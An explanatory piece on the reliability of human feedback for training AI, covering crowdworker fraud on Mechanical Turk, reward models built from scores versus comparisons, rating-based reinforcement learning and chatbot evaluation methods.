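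Researchers outside the company came to the same conclusion. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) examined 38 surveys with 24,930 respondents and ran two new studies. They found little evidence of bots, but people using private servers gave substantially worse answers than others. The number of these respondents jumped in 2018, though the problem probably began much earlier. Talk of bots continued, partly because researchers used the word loosely. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys*, for example, also applies it to "click farms", where people fill in surveys indiscriminately.

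### How bad answers dilute a result

Ahler and colleagues ran three surveys to measure how common bad answers were and how much harm they did. They flagged a response as suspicious if its IP address was foreign, blacklisted, missing or shared with another response. They also asked about rare circumstances, such as having an artificial limb, belonging to a gang or sleeping more than ten hours, and flagged anyone who reported two or more. In 2020 they also asked for the date in the form 00/00/0000, to spot people who didn't put the month first as Americans do.

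| | August 2018 | June 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,503 | 409 |
| Minimum approval rate | 95% | none | 95% |
| Suspicious address | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Two or more rare circumstances | 6% | 30% | 21% |
| Either of these | 25% | 38% | 27% |
| Either of these, or an unexpected date | not asked | almost 50% | 35% |

These signs are indirect. Two people in one household can share an address, and an immigrant to the United States may still write the day before the month. But it is hard to explain innocently why 20 percent of respondents in July 2020 claimed to have an artificial limb. Ahler and colleagues call most of this "trolling", meaning joke answers. People who say yes to questions they don't understand would produce the same pattern, and the survey could not fully separate the two.

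To see why such answers matter, suppose that 60 percent of people like telephone system A and 40 percent like system B, and that 100 workers rate each. If 25 of each hundred answer by tossing a coin, the number of favourable ratings will on average be:

system A: 75 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.5 = 57.5

system B: 75 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.5 = 42.5

The difference falls from 20 points to 15. When some people answer at random, the difference is multiplied by the share of people who answered properly. The researcher then has to pay for about 78 percent more ratings to detect the difference (1 ÷ 0.75²).

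If the 25 careless workers always say yes instead, system A scores 70 and system B scores 55. The difference is again 15 points, so the comparison still favours the right system, but both systems look much better than they are. The distortion is worst for rare events. In 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a survey in which 4 percent of Americans reported drinking or gargling bleach or other household cleaners to avoid COVID-19. According to Moss, when CloudResearch repeated the survey with quality checks, only people who failed the checks reported the most dangerous behaviour.

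Ahler and colleagues measured dilution in an experiment within their June 2020 survey. Respondents read that unemployment had fallen from 5.0 to 4.8 percent in 2016, "when Barack Obama was President" for half of them and "when Republicans controlled both Houses of Congress" for the rest. Unflagged respondents judged the change 12.5 percentage points more favourably when the wording credited their own party. The effect was 5.3 points among flagged respondents, so they weren't all answering at random, and about 10 points for both groups together. Including flagged respondents weakened the effect by 28 percent, averaged over this question and a similar one about inflation. In an experiment from the 2018 survey, which required a 95 percent approval rate, the loss was about 10 percent.

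### Fourteen valid people out of 529

The most alarming estimate came from *Too Good to Be True* (Webb and Tangney, 2022). Webb posted a 45- to 50-minute survey about suicidal thoughts for people aged 18 to 24. Within 90 minutes it had 529 respondents, all supposedly in the United States and with approval rates above 95 percent. Webb then removed respondents in six steps.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
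|---|---|---|
| Wrong age or first language | 193 | 336 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form twice | 136 | 200 |
| Did not finish | 60 | 140 |
| Failed an attention check | 16 | 124 |
| Finished in under 20 minutes | 47 | 77 |
| Gave unusual written answers | 63 | 14 |

Webb and Tangney concluded that at best 2.6 percent of the sample was valid, and described the 14 remaining responses as the only data from human beings. They presented this as one researcher's experience and a warning, but many readers took the figure to apply to the whole platform.

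Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object that most of the 529 never took part. A laboratory study would not count people who were too old for it, or who left before the end, as bad data. The failure rates were not unusual either. Between 25 and 45 percent of laboratory participants misunderstand parts of a consent form, and at least 14 percent fail attention checks similar to those that about 10 percent failed here. Cuskley and Sulik also blame the survey itself, which was more than twice as long as they consider reasonable online and, they estimate, paid about $6. It asked people to write ten sentences about who they were and ten more about who they would be in the future. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, a separate reply, also attributes much of the result to the study's design.

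The estimate is less extreme if it counts only the 140 people who qualified and finished. Of these, 63 (45 percent) failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Cuskley and Sulik cite research with a similar figure, in which 40 percent of unscreened workers gave unacceptable data. The remaining disagreement is about the written answers. Cuskley and Sulik point out that people in their early twenties may well expect to "get married" or "buy a car", but Webb and Tangney had noticed several respondents listing the same phrases in the same order, which ordinary life plans do not explain.

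Sulik gives a much lower figure in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), where he estimates that 5 to 10 percent of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. This can only refer to platforms with some quality control, because in the same interview he compares using raw Mechanical Turk data to drinking from a river below a sewage outflow. The 97 percent estimate covers everyone who opened one badly suited survey, the 40 percent estimate unscreened Mechanical Turk workers, and the 5 to 10 percent estimate participants on platforms that check them.

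### The people behind the answers

Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, found fairly direct evidence that most of the bad answers came from fraudulent users outside the United States. They ran four studies over five years on Mechanical Turk, Lucid (a survey marketplace) and other platforms. Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data were shown objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96 percent gave the Indian names. The workers also made errors typical of people, such as guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number.

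The researchers then invited suspicious participants to video calls. On the first call, Moss saw several men at computers in a dim room, none of whom spoke enough English to hold a conversation. They had come for the $25 fee. Moss excluded that account, but the same men appeared at another interview the next day. Other participants said their favourite thing to do in New York was visit the Grand Canyon. Some worked in organised groups, while others shared an account with their family and saw nothing wrong with it.

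CloudResearch has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to workers it has vetted, so it benefits if screening can solve the fraud problem. Leib Litman, one of the authors, cofounded the company, and Aaron Moss works there. The conclusion that people were responsible does not depend on the company, since Kennedy and colleagues also found little sign of bots and every respondent whom Ahler and colleagues tested passed their bot check. The company's estimate that 65,000 of about 165,000 vetted workers gave junk data calls for more caution. Most of its studies also predate AI agents that can complete a survey unaided.

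These workers tended to say yes, even to questions about impossible things, which is the most important detail for anyone collecting ratings. Random answers would pull a satisfaction score towards the middle, but workers who agree with everything push it up. They share a bias in the same direction as the Cambridge callers who overlooked failures.

### Rating stories

Most of this research dealt with surveys, but Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested workers on a task closer to rating a conversation. They took 200 story openings written by people on Reddit and had GPT-2, an early language model, write stories from the same prompts. Each text was at most 150 words. Three workers rated each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. All the workers in the table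 below came from English-speaking countries and had approval rates above 90 percent and at least 1,000 approved tasks. Three English teachers did the same task.

| Raters and text | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
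| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The stories and settings were identical on all three days, but the workers were different. Scores for the same human-written stories varied by up to 0.36 points between days, and a researcher with only the day 3 ratings would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were about as relevant and enjoyable as the human ones. Agreement between raters was poor on all three days. For coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 on day 1, −0.03 on day 2 (slightly less agreement than expected by chance) and 0.13 on day 3.

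The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handles well. They had an advantage over the workers because the same three teachers rated both sets, a week apart, so a strict teacher was strict with both. Workers who rated a human story and a GPT-2 story together also noticed the difference, but the gaps between their ratings were about two thirds the size of the teachers' on coherence, relevance and enjoyment. The gaps would shrink this much if a third of the workers answered at random, but also if the workers were less discerning than the teachers.

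Many workers cannot have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk's timer overstated their reading time, because people accepted several tasks at once and left them open. For one worker it showed an average of 360 seconds per story, but the gaps between submissions showed that half the stories had taken 13 seconds or less. Teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written stories. Excluding everyone whose median time per story was under 40 seconds removed 42 percent of the ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 percent in individual experiments.

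Expert ratings were not very consistent either. The teachers' alpha for coherence was only 0.14 on human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. When two of them rated their most disputed stories again, one of them contradicted his or her own earlier rating in about 20 percent of cases. After discussion, they agreed on 80 percent of these stories. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, but most workers rated only one or two. Hiring teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, compared with $144 for workers.

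### What the defences catch

The usual first defence was a minimum approval rate, which seemed sufficient in the early 2010s. Buhrmester and colleagues cite evidence that requiring a 95 percent rate reduced inattention as effectively as attention checks did. Approval rates became less useful because requesters approve almost everything. Checking takes time, rejecting bad work often saves only a few cents, and rejected workers can leave the requester a bad review. By one estimate that Karpinska and colleagues cite, 95 percent of workers had an approval rate of 98 percent or higher. When Karpinska and colleagues raised their requirements to a 99 percent approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35 percent of ratings still came from workers who were too fast.

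Experience looked like a better signal to Ahler and colleagues. In July 2020, only about 10 percent of responses from people with more than 1,000 completed tasks met the broadest definition of low quality, compared with 35 percent overall. However, respondents reported their own task counts, so dishonest ones could have lied. Experienced workers also responded most strongly to the experiment about unemployment, either because they read carefully or because they had learned to guess what researchers hoped to find. Requiring a high task count also excludes honest newcomers, and cheats can buy accounts that meet it. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) found Facebook groups selling accounts with 95 percent approval and 5,000 tasks. Amazon charges requesters extra for selected workers with its "Master" label, but a study cited in *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*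 (2022) found that using them did not improve data quality.

Qualification tests ask people to show that they can do the task before they start. Language matters for rating English text. Workers from countries where English is not the main language gave the human stories a coherence score of 3.45, well below the other groups, and agreed with each other no more than would be expected by chance. But a fixed test becomes less useful as cheats learn the answers. In 2018 the eggplant question caught nearly everyone at the suspicious locations. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020), Ryan found that people who had given nonsensical or plagiarised written answers did quite well when they could choose the vegetable's name from a list. Such questions can also exclude honest immigrants who know the vegetable as a brinjal.

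Attention checks are instructions hidden among the questions, such as "Select 'Somewhat like me' for this statement". They catch people who are not reading, but passing one proves little. Most of the respondents who passed Webb's checks failed a later step. Attentive people also fail them occasionally. If a careful worker passes each check 95 percent of the time, the chance of failing at least one of five is 23 percent, but the chance of failing two or more is only 2 percent. Cuskley and Sulik therefore exclude people only after a second failure. This matters to workers because a rejection costs them the payment and lowers the approval rate that other requesters look at.

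Repeating an item tests whether a rater is consistent, not whether they are careful. Someone who always answers yes passes, while the teachers, who were trying, sometimes contradicted themselves. Pairs of opposite items are better at revealing carelessness. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* used 27 such pairs, including "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, and on two other platforms the answers to most pairs were negatively correlated. On Mechanical Turk, over 96 percent of the pairs were positively correlated, and removing people who failed common attention checks did not solve the problem. For ratings of a telephone call, a requester could ask both whether the system gave the caller what they wanted and whether the caller left without it.

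Answering quickly is a less certain sign of bad data than the story ratings suggest. In the 2018 survey by Ahler and colleagues, the fastest respondents did not give worse data, and suspicious respondents took almost three minutes longer than others. Rejecting fast answers makes most sense when everyone must read the same passage and nobody could have read it in the time recorded. At least before language models could write the answers, asking for a written explanation exposed many people who had passed every other check. But it takes honest workers longer, and many of them find it frustrating.

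Higher pay is fairer, but does not by itself make people careful. Karpinska and colleagues paid 20 cents a story, intending workers who took 50 to 55 seconds to earn at least $14 an hour. A worker who spent 13 seconds was earning at a rate of $55 an hour, so paying more per story would have increased the reward for not reading. Ahler and colleagues warn that unusually high pay also attracts people who pretend to be eligible, while very low pay may reduce effort. They suggest promising workers a bonus for honest, thoughtful work instead of refusing to pay for bad work. An honest worker who fails a check by mistake then loses the bonus, but keeps the basic payment and a clean record.

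## Choosing between scores and comparisons, 2017 to 2026

People who rate a free service have no payment to cheat for, but their ratings can still be useless for training. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish, and when a shopper moved the mouse over a title, the site showed the English original and invited the shopper to rate the translation out of five stars. It collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles this way. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a translation program with these ratings but were unable to.

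The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also appear in one that a person wrote. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The program had learned from other kinds of text and scored 28.4 on product titles. After training with the star ratings as rewards, it scored 28.2. The researchers then shuffled the ratings at random among the titles and trained it again, and it scored 28.2.

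The site's old translations were more useful than their star ratings. Training the program to reproduce the translations raised its score to 34.5. Training it on only those with five stars gave 34.4, and training it on a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, so selecting by stars made no significant difference.

A reward model did not make the ratings useful either. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the stars that shoppers gave to new titles. Training against it raised the predicted reward, but the corrections needed per 100 words rose from 58 to 64. The reward model had overrated translations with serious faults.

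To find out what was wrong with the shoppers' star ratings, the researchers had three bilingual annotators re-rate 1,000 of the titles. The correlation between the annotators' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05. This does not prove that the shoppers were wrong, because the annotators hardly agreed with each other (their kappa was 0.12). Shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. But the translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and split up the name of a variety, Purple King, so the shoppers' low rating may have been justified.

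Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase. If so, the ratings were not valid.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with shoppers' search queries. Someone looking for a bicycle lock might search for "candado" and click on a title that used another Spanish word for lock, "cerradura". They rewarded the program for using the shopper's words. Its titles then scored 68 out of 100 for matching the queries, compared with 63 for a program trained only to imitate old translations, although BLEU barely changed.

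### Which kinds of noise do harm

A year earlier, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, had tested how much noise this kind of training can tolerate. They replaced the human raters with a program that computed a BLEU score for each sentence and then distorted it. They trained two translation models, one from German and one from Chinese, each on about 165,000 sentences with one rating per sentence.

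Coarse ratings did little damage. Rounding the scores to six levels didn't reduce the improvement, and the translators still improved when every rating was either 0 or 1. Generous raters reduced the improvement by 7 percent at most. Harsh raters mattered only in the extreme case, where a score of 0.3 shrank to 0.008 and the improvement fell by up to 35 percent. A harsh rater still gives better translations higher scores, so the ratings keep most of their information.

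Inconsistency did the most harm. Nguyen and colleagues simulated it realistically, using 7,200 sentences that several Mechanical Turk workers had scored from 0 to 100. The workers differed most over middling translations, and a translation that averaged 50 could easily get individual scores from 20 to 80. With this much variation, the translation systems improved by about 30 percent less than with exact scores, but with a fifth as much variation they improved just as much.

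These results suggest that 148,000 ratings should have produced at least some improvement at eBay. The training method worked on product titles with simulated ratings. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the simulated ratings contained mostly random error, while the shoppers' ratings had no measurable connection with quality.

### Students rate the same translations both ways

The eBay failure did not show whether a better way of asking would give better ratings. Many researchers assumed that comparisons were easier to give than scores, and OpenAI's Ziegler and colleagues later chose comparisons for that reason. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested the assumption on 800 English translations of German talks.

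The translations formed 400 pairs, each with two versions of a sentence that were similar in length but far apart on an automatic measure of quality. Sixteen university students scored the translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw them in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether each student answered consistently. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement.

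| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | not possible |
| After also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| After removing disputed items instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Agreement was at first equally poor for scores and comparisons. Standardising the scores improved it, but no similar correction exists for comparisons. The students who made comparisons contradicted themselves less often, but there were so few people that the difference could be due to chance.

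The researchers then removed the students who were least consistent with themselves, which left eight scorers and five comparers. Unlike filtering by agreement, this does not penalise students for having unusual standards. In a later overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the resulting figures, 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons, as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge. That slightly overstates the evidence, because scores had the advantage only after filtering, the two groups had different cutoffs, and only five comparers remained. The students found comparisons slightly easier, rating them 5.7 against 4.8 for scores on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

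Raters who gave scores struggled to weigh different kinds of error, or to rate a long sentence with one serious mistake, while those who compared versions struggled when both were similar or equally bad. They split eight to six on one pair that differed mainly in whether pension plans "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" or "offered people anything between" those numbers.

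### Fitting a reward model to scores or comparisons

With scores, the reward model learns by regression. For each translation it predicts a number, and training reduces the average squared error:

error = (raters' average score − predicted score)²

Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each student's scores, averaged them for each translation and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1. If a translation's rescaled average is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, the squared error is 0.09, and training raises the prediction.

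A comparison does not provide a number to aim at. The usual solution is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each translation a score, and the formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one translation to the other:

probability that B beats A = exp(score of B) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Suppose the model scores translation A at 0.2 and translation B at 0.7. The formula gives B a probability of 2.01 ÷ (1.22 + 2.01), or 0.62, of being preferred. If 11 of 14 raters preferred B, a share of 0.79, that probability is too low. Training raises B's score and lowers A's until the gap is about 1.3, where the formula gives 0.79.

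The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 10.2 and 10.7 would give the same probability as 0.2 and 0.7. If only one rater has compared A and B, the formula can never match the result exactly, because the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. The gap would keep growing unless other comparisons, or limits set by the developers, restrained it.

Kreutzer and colleagues used both kinds of reward model to train the same translation program.

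| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 |
| Students' scores, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on scores | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on computed scores | 28.2 |

The students' scores improved the program by 1.1 points and did almost as well as scores computed from correct translations. The reward model trained on scores also predicted the quality of new translations better than the one trained on comparisons, with a correlation of 0.22 against 0.13. This may be partly because 800 translations provide 800 scores but only 400 comparisons.

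It is unclear how much the students' ratings of so few translations contributed to the gain. The reward models also trained on 90,000 other translations with computed scores, which supplied about 80 percent of their training batches, and the researchers did not report a run without the students' ratings. Removing the inconsistent scorers made the ratings more reliable, nearly doubling alpha, but did not improve the translator. BLEU stayed at 28.1, perhaps because averaging over 16 people had already removed much of the random error.

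### Good or bad, or a number from 0 to 10

Developers who choose scores must also choose a scale. Robot researchers have mostly used two options, good and bad, because they expected finer scores to be noisy. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested this with 90 Mechanical Turk workers, who watched a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half rated each movement as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10.

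The workers rated 200 three-second clips. The last 100 repeated the first 100, but nobody told the workers. Workers who had two options gave the same answer 76 percent of the time. Workers who rated with numbers gave the same number 25 percent of the time, but came within two points of their first answer 78 percent of the time.

Workers answering at random would repeat a good/bad rating half the time and come within two points of their first rating on the longer scale about 40 percent of the time. Compared with chance, the numerical ratings were therefore at least as consistent as the good/bad ratings, even with two points of difference allowed. Both groups took about half an hour.

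Workers' standards drifted in both groups. On the second viewing, 48 of the 90 workers became noticeably more generous and 26 became stricter. Answers changed by a statistically significant amount for 15 of the 45 workers given two options and 27 of the 45 using numbers. A finer scale makes such changes easier to detect, so the higher count does not show that the workers using numbers were less stable.

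Yu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the robot's policy on each worker's ratings. The raw scores worked no better than the good/bad answers. They therefore developed a filter called STEADY, which sorts each worker's scores into a high group and a low group as they arrive, putting each new score in whichever group leaves the two further apart. The high group counts as praise and the low group as criticism, so a 6 can be praise from a strict worker and criticism from a generous one. Scores far from the other group count for more.

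Policies trained on the filtered numbers earned 4.2 points more than those trained on good/bad answers, on a scale from −50 to 14. Treating every number above 5 as praise worked much less well than filtering. However, the task was simple, and the researchers had used the same ratings to develop the filter. They also did not test ordinary standardising, which might have given some of the same benefit with less effort.

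### Rating-based reinforcement learning

By 2024, the standard feedback for teaching simulated robots was a comparison, in which a person watched two short clips and chose the better one. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that someone who sees two bad clips cannot report that both are bad. They instead show the person one clip at a time and ask for a rating, such as bad, acceptable or good.

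The reward model predicts a reward for every moment of a clip and adds these up. White and colleagues rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into one interval per class. They set the boundaries according to how many clips the person has put in each class. If someone has called four of ten clips bad, the first boundary falls between the fourth and fifth lowest totals, so a strict person gets a wide interval for "bad".

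The model then needs a probability for each class. For a clip with total R, and a class whose interval runs from L to U, it computes a weight:

weight = exp(−k × (R − L) × (R − U))

A class's weight exceeds 1 when R lies inside its interval, and is largest when R is in the middle. The probability of the class is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number k sets how sharply the model distinguishes between classes.

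Suppose k is 30, the boundaries are at 0.4 and 0.7, and a clip has a predicted total of 0.5. The weights for bad, acceptable and good are 0.22, 1.82 and 0.05, which gives probabilities of 11, 87 and 2 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the person chose. It is 0.14 if the person called the clip acceptable. If the person called it good, the loss is 3.74, and training would raise the clip's predicted total.

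The best number of classes depended on the task. With simulated ratings, a two-legged walker learned better with more classes, while a four-legged robot did worse with more than three. When one of the researchers rated a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. This test had only one rater and three runs per setting, so the range is only a rough guide.

Twenty people without special knowledge then tried both formats for 30 minutes each. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than nine comparisons, although each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips per minute that way. Most found ratings less demanding and less frustrating, but they liked the two formats equally. Robots trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better. White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three most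 successful participants in each task, but this result is unreliable because those participants were picked after the results were known.

The study supports the claim that rating single clips is quicker and less tiring, but because these 20 people could choose only good or bad, it did not test whether ordinary people give useful ratings on a longer scale.

Later work has mostly changed how the reward model uses the classes. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that the earlier loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of its interval, even if some good clips are much better than others. Their method takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total and averages the squared differences between ranks and classes. If clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3,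 or 0.67. The loss falls to zero once the order is right, however far apart the totals are.

This method needs no boundaries, and the number of classes can change during training, so raters can distinguish several degrees of bad performance while the robot is still clumsy. It matched or beat both the earlier method and comparisons on simulated ratings, and it beat the earlier method with human raters. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the method can recover every reward function consistent with the ratings, but the proof assumes raters never make mistakes.

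*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats a rating both as a class and as a point on a continuous scale, and learns how much weight to give each. This worked better than using either one alone. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using rated clips to train the policy as well as the reward model, by steering the robot away from behaviour that people rated poorly.

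Other researchers have tried to make comparisons more efficient. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used one tool to compare groups of behaviours and another to compare two at a time. The groupwise tool produced a better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance 17 percent of the time. The experts found the pairwise tool easier to use.

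### Rating a chatbot by the reply or by the conversation

Raters of a conversation must also choose whether to judge each reply or wait until the end. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the options using chatbots from Facebook's research laboratory. In each conversation, a crowd worker and a chatbot sent six messages each.

In one version, the worker saw a reply from each of two chatbots at every turn, and the conversation continued with the one the worker chose. In another, the worker read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. In the third, the worker talked to a single chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

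The researchers compared their main chatbot with three others they expected to be worse. One gave shorter replies, one was a much smaller model, and one had learned from Reddit posts without further training on dialogue. The table shows how often the main chatbot won on which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation. For the single-chatbot methods, the researchers calculated this by randomly drawing one rating for each of two chatbots and checking which was higher.

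| Opponent | Two replies at each turn | Two whole conversations | Single chatbot, each reply | Single chatbot, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing between replies was by far the best way to detect that a chatbot lacked dialogue training. That chatbot often gave replies that made little sense in context, which was obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation but less noticeable to readers of finished transcripts. The smaller model was hard to tell apart from the larger one by any method, though scores given at the end of the conversation worked slightly better than the rest.

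The 93 percent partly reflects how Smith and colleagues counted. They ignored the first turn, which was mostly greetings, and counted each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot had won more turns. When every choice counted equally, the figure was 80 percent. In the comparison with the smaller model, the main chatbot did worst on the first turn, possibly because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

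A higher win rate does not always mean a better method. When workers saw two chatbots side by side, the difference in length was easy to notice, and they tended to choose the longer replies. People who talked to one chatbot at a time cared much less about length. If users want longer replies, the comparisons detected a real advantage that the scores missed. Otherwise, the comparisons magnified a bias, and a system trained on them would learn to be wordy.

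Single scores also varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. Later replies seemed to influence the final score more than earlier ones, so a chatbot that recovered from a bad start could score better than one that began well and then declined. Choosing between replies avoids this problem, but it cannot capture qualities that appear only over a whole conversation.

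In a mix of ratings from the two comparison methods, with one choice between replies for every five between conversations, the main chatbot won 80, 54 and 69 percent of the time against the three opponents. The mixed ratings could still detect differences in length, but lost most of the advantage in detecting the lack of dialogue training.

### When to use which

Scores are the practical choice when people see only one output, and necessary when a developer has to know whether a system is good enough to release. A scale of about five points is usually enough, because simulated translators did no worse with six levels and raters struggle to distinguish many levels. The eBay ratings show that the question must also make clear what people should judge.

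Comparisons are more useful than scores when two systems are close in quality or when raters change from day to day, because one person judges both outputs together. They work poorly when the outputs are nearly identical. Developers should also check whether raters are simply choosing the longer answer.

Recent experiments with AI models as judges mostly favour comparisons over scores. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the correlation between two models' judgements of the same advice was 0.71 when they compared it with a reference answer and 0.36 when they scored it separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven separate scores per answer but fewer than two comparisons. Comparisons also matched people's rankings more often. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*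 (2026) reports that a scale built from AI judges' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. These results may not hold for human judges, who can tire of reading two texts.

A developer can also collect both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose score the model learns along with the others. In the simplest case, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to ratings as well as comparisons. Suppose translations A and B have scores of 0.2 and 0.7, and the neutral item has a score of 1. Raters will prefer B to A 62 percent of the time, but only 43 percent will give B a favourable rating and 31 percent will give A one. The ratings show that neither translation is very good, which the comparison alone cannot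 show.

Fageot and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, combining ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone when the order of the best items matters most. Ratings are cheap enough to sort a large collection roughly, but many of the best items end up with the top score. The remaining money then goes on comparisons to rank those items.

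## Learning from users' votes and reactions, 2016 to 2026

People who chat with a machine to pass the time have no set task, so researchers cannot judge the conversation by whether a task was completed. They can ask users for a rating, but few give one. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 1 to 3 percent of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

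Explicit feedback is feedback that users give on purpose, such as scores and clicks. Implicit feedback, such as an angry reply or a long conversation, is available from nearly every user but can be ambiguous. A person may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them.

Open conversation also makes it hard to decide which reply deserves the credit. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a user who asks to talk about politics. A joke may please the user at first, but the user may be disappointed a minute later if the chatbot cannot discuss politics. A short news story may please the user less at first but lead to questions that the chatbot can answer.

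### Crowd labels and real users' scores

Serban and colleagues in Montreal built their chatbot for the 2017 Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for systems that could hold a spoken conversation on popular topics. Members of the public talked to it through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which asked them at the end for an optional score from 1 to 5.

The chatbot contained 22 smaller programs. Some retrieved text from news sites or Reddit, some generated sentences and some followed templates. Each could propose a reply, and a policy chose among the proposals. To train the policy, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers the last few lines of a conversation with four possible replies, and asked them to rate how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. They collected 199,678 ratings.

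The researchers noticed when reading the labels that workers often overrated replies that would fit almost any conversation. Such a reply is acceptable once but tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it, and the workers were judging only one turn. The researchers corrected this shared bias by hand. They lowered every 5 to a 4 for four of the programs that mostly produced generic replies. They also took a point off any reply made up entirely of common words such as "you" and "the".

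Users' scores were harder to learn from. The team fitted a reward model to 4,340 scored conversations, but its predictions correlated only 0.19 with the scores of new users. Its average squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average score. One misunderstanding at the end could spoil a good conversation, and scores probably also depended on speech recognition, the user's mood and whether the user was a child. The researchers acknowledged that leaving out conversations without scores introduced a significant bias. People who quit without scoring had probably found the chatbot very poor, or wanted something it could not do, such as play a game.

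One of their training methods combined explicit and implicit feedback. It divided a user's final score equally among the chatbot's replies, but gave a reply zero if the user's next remark was negative. In a ten-turn conversation with a score of 4, each reply would get 0.4, except for one followed by an angry remark, which would get 0.

Another method used a simulator that sorted users' remarks into 60 types by purpose, mood and whether they were generic. When the policy chose a reply, the simulator predicted the type of the user's next remark and continued from a recorded conversation that contained a remark of that type. This method also relied on crowd workers' labels, because the reward for each reply was the label a crowd worker would probably have given it.

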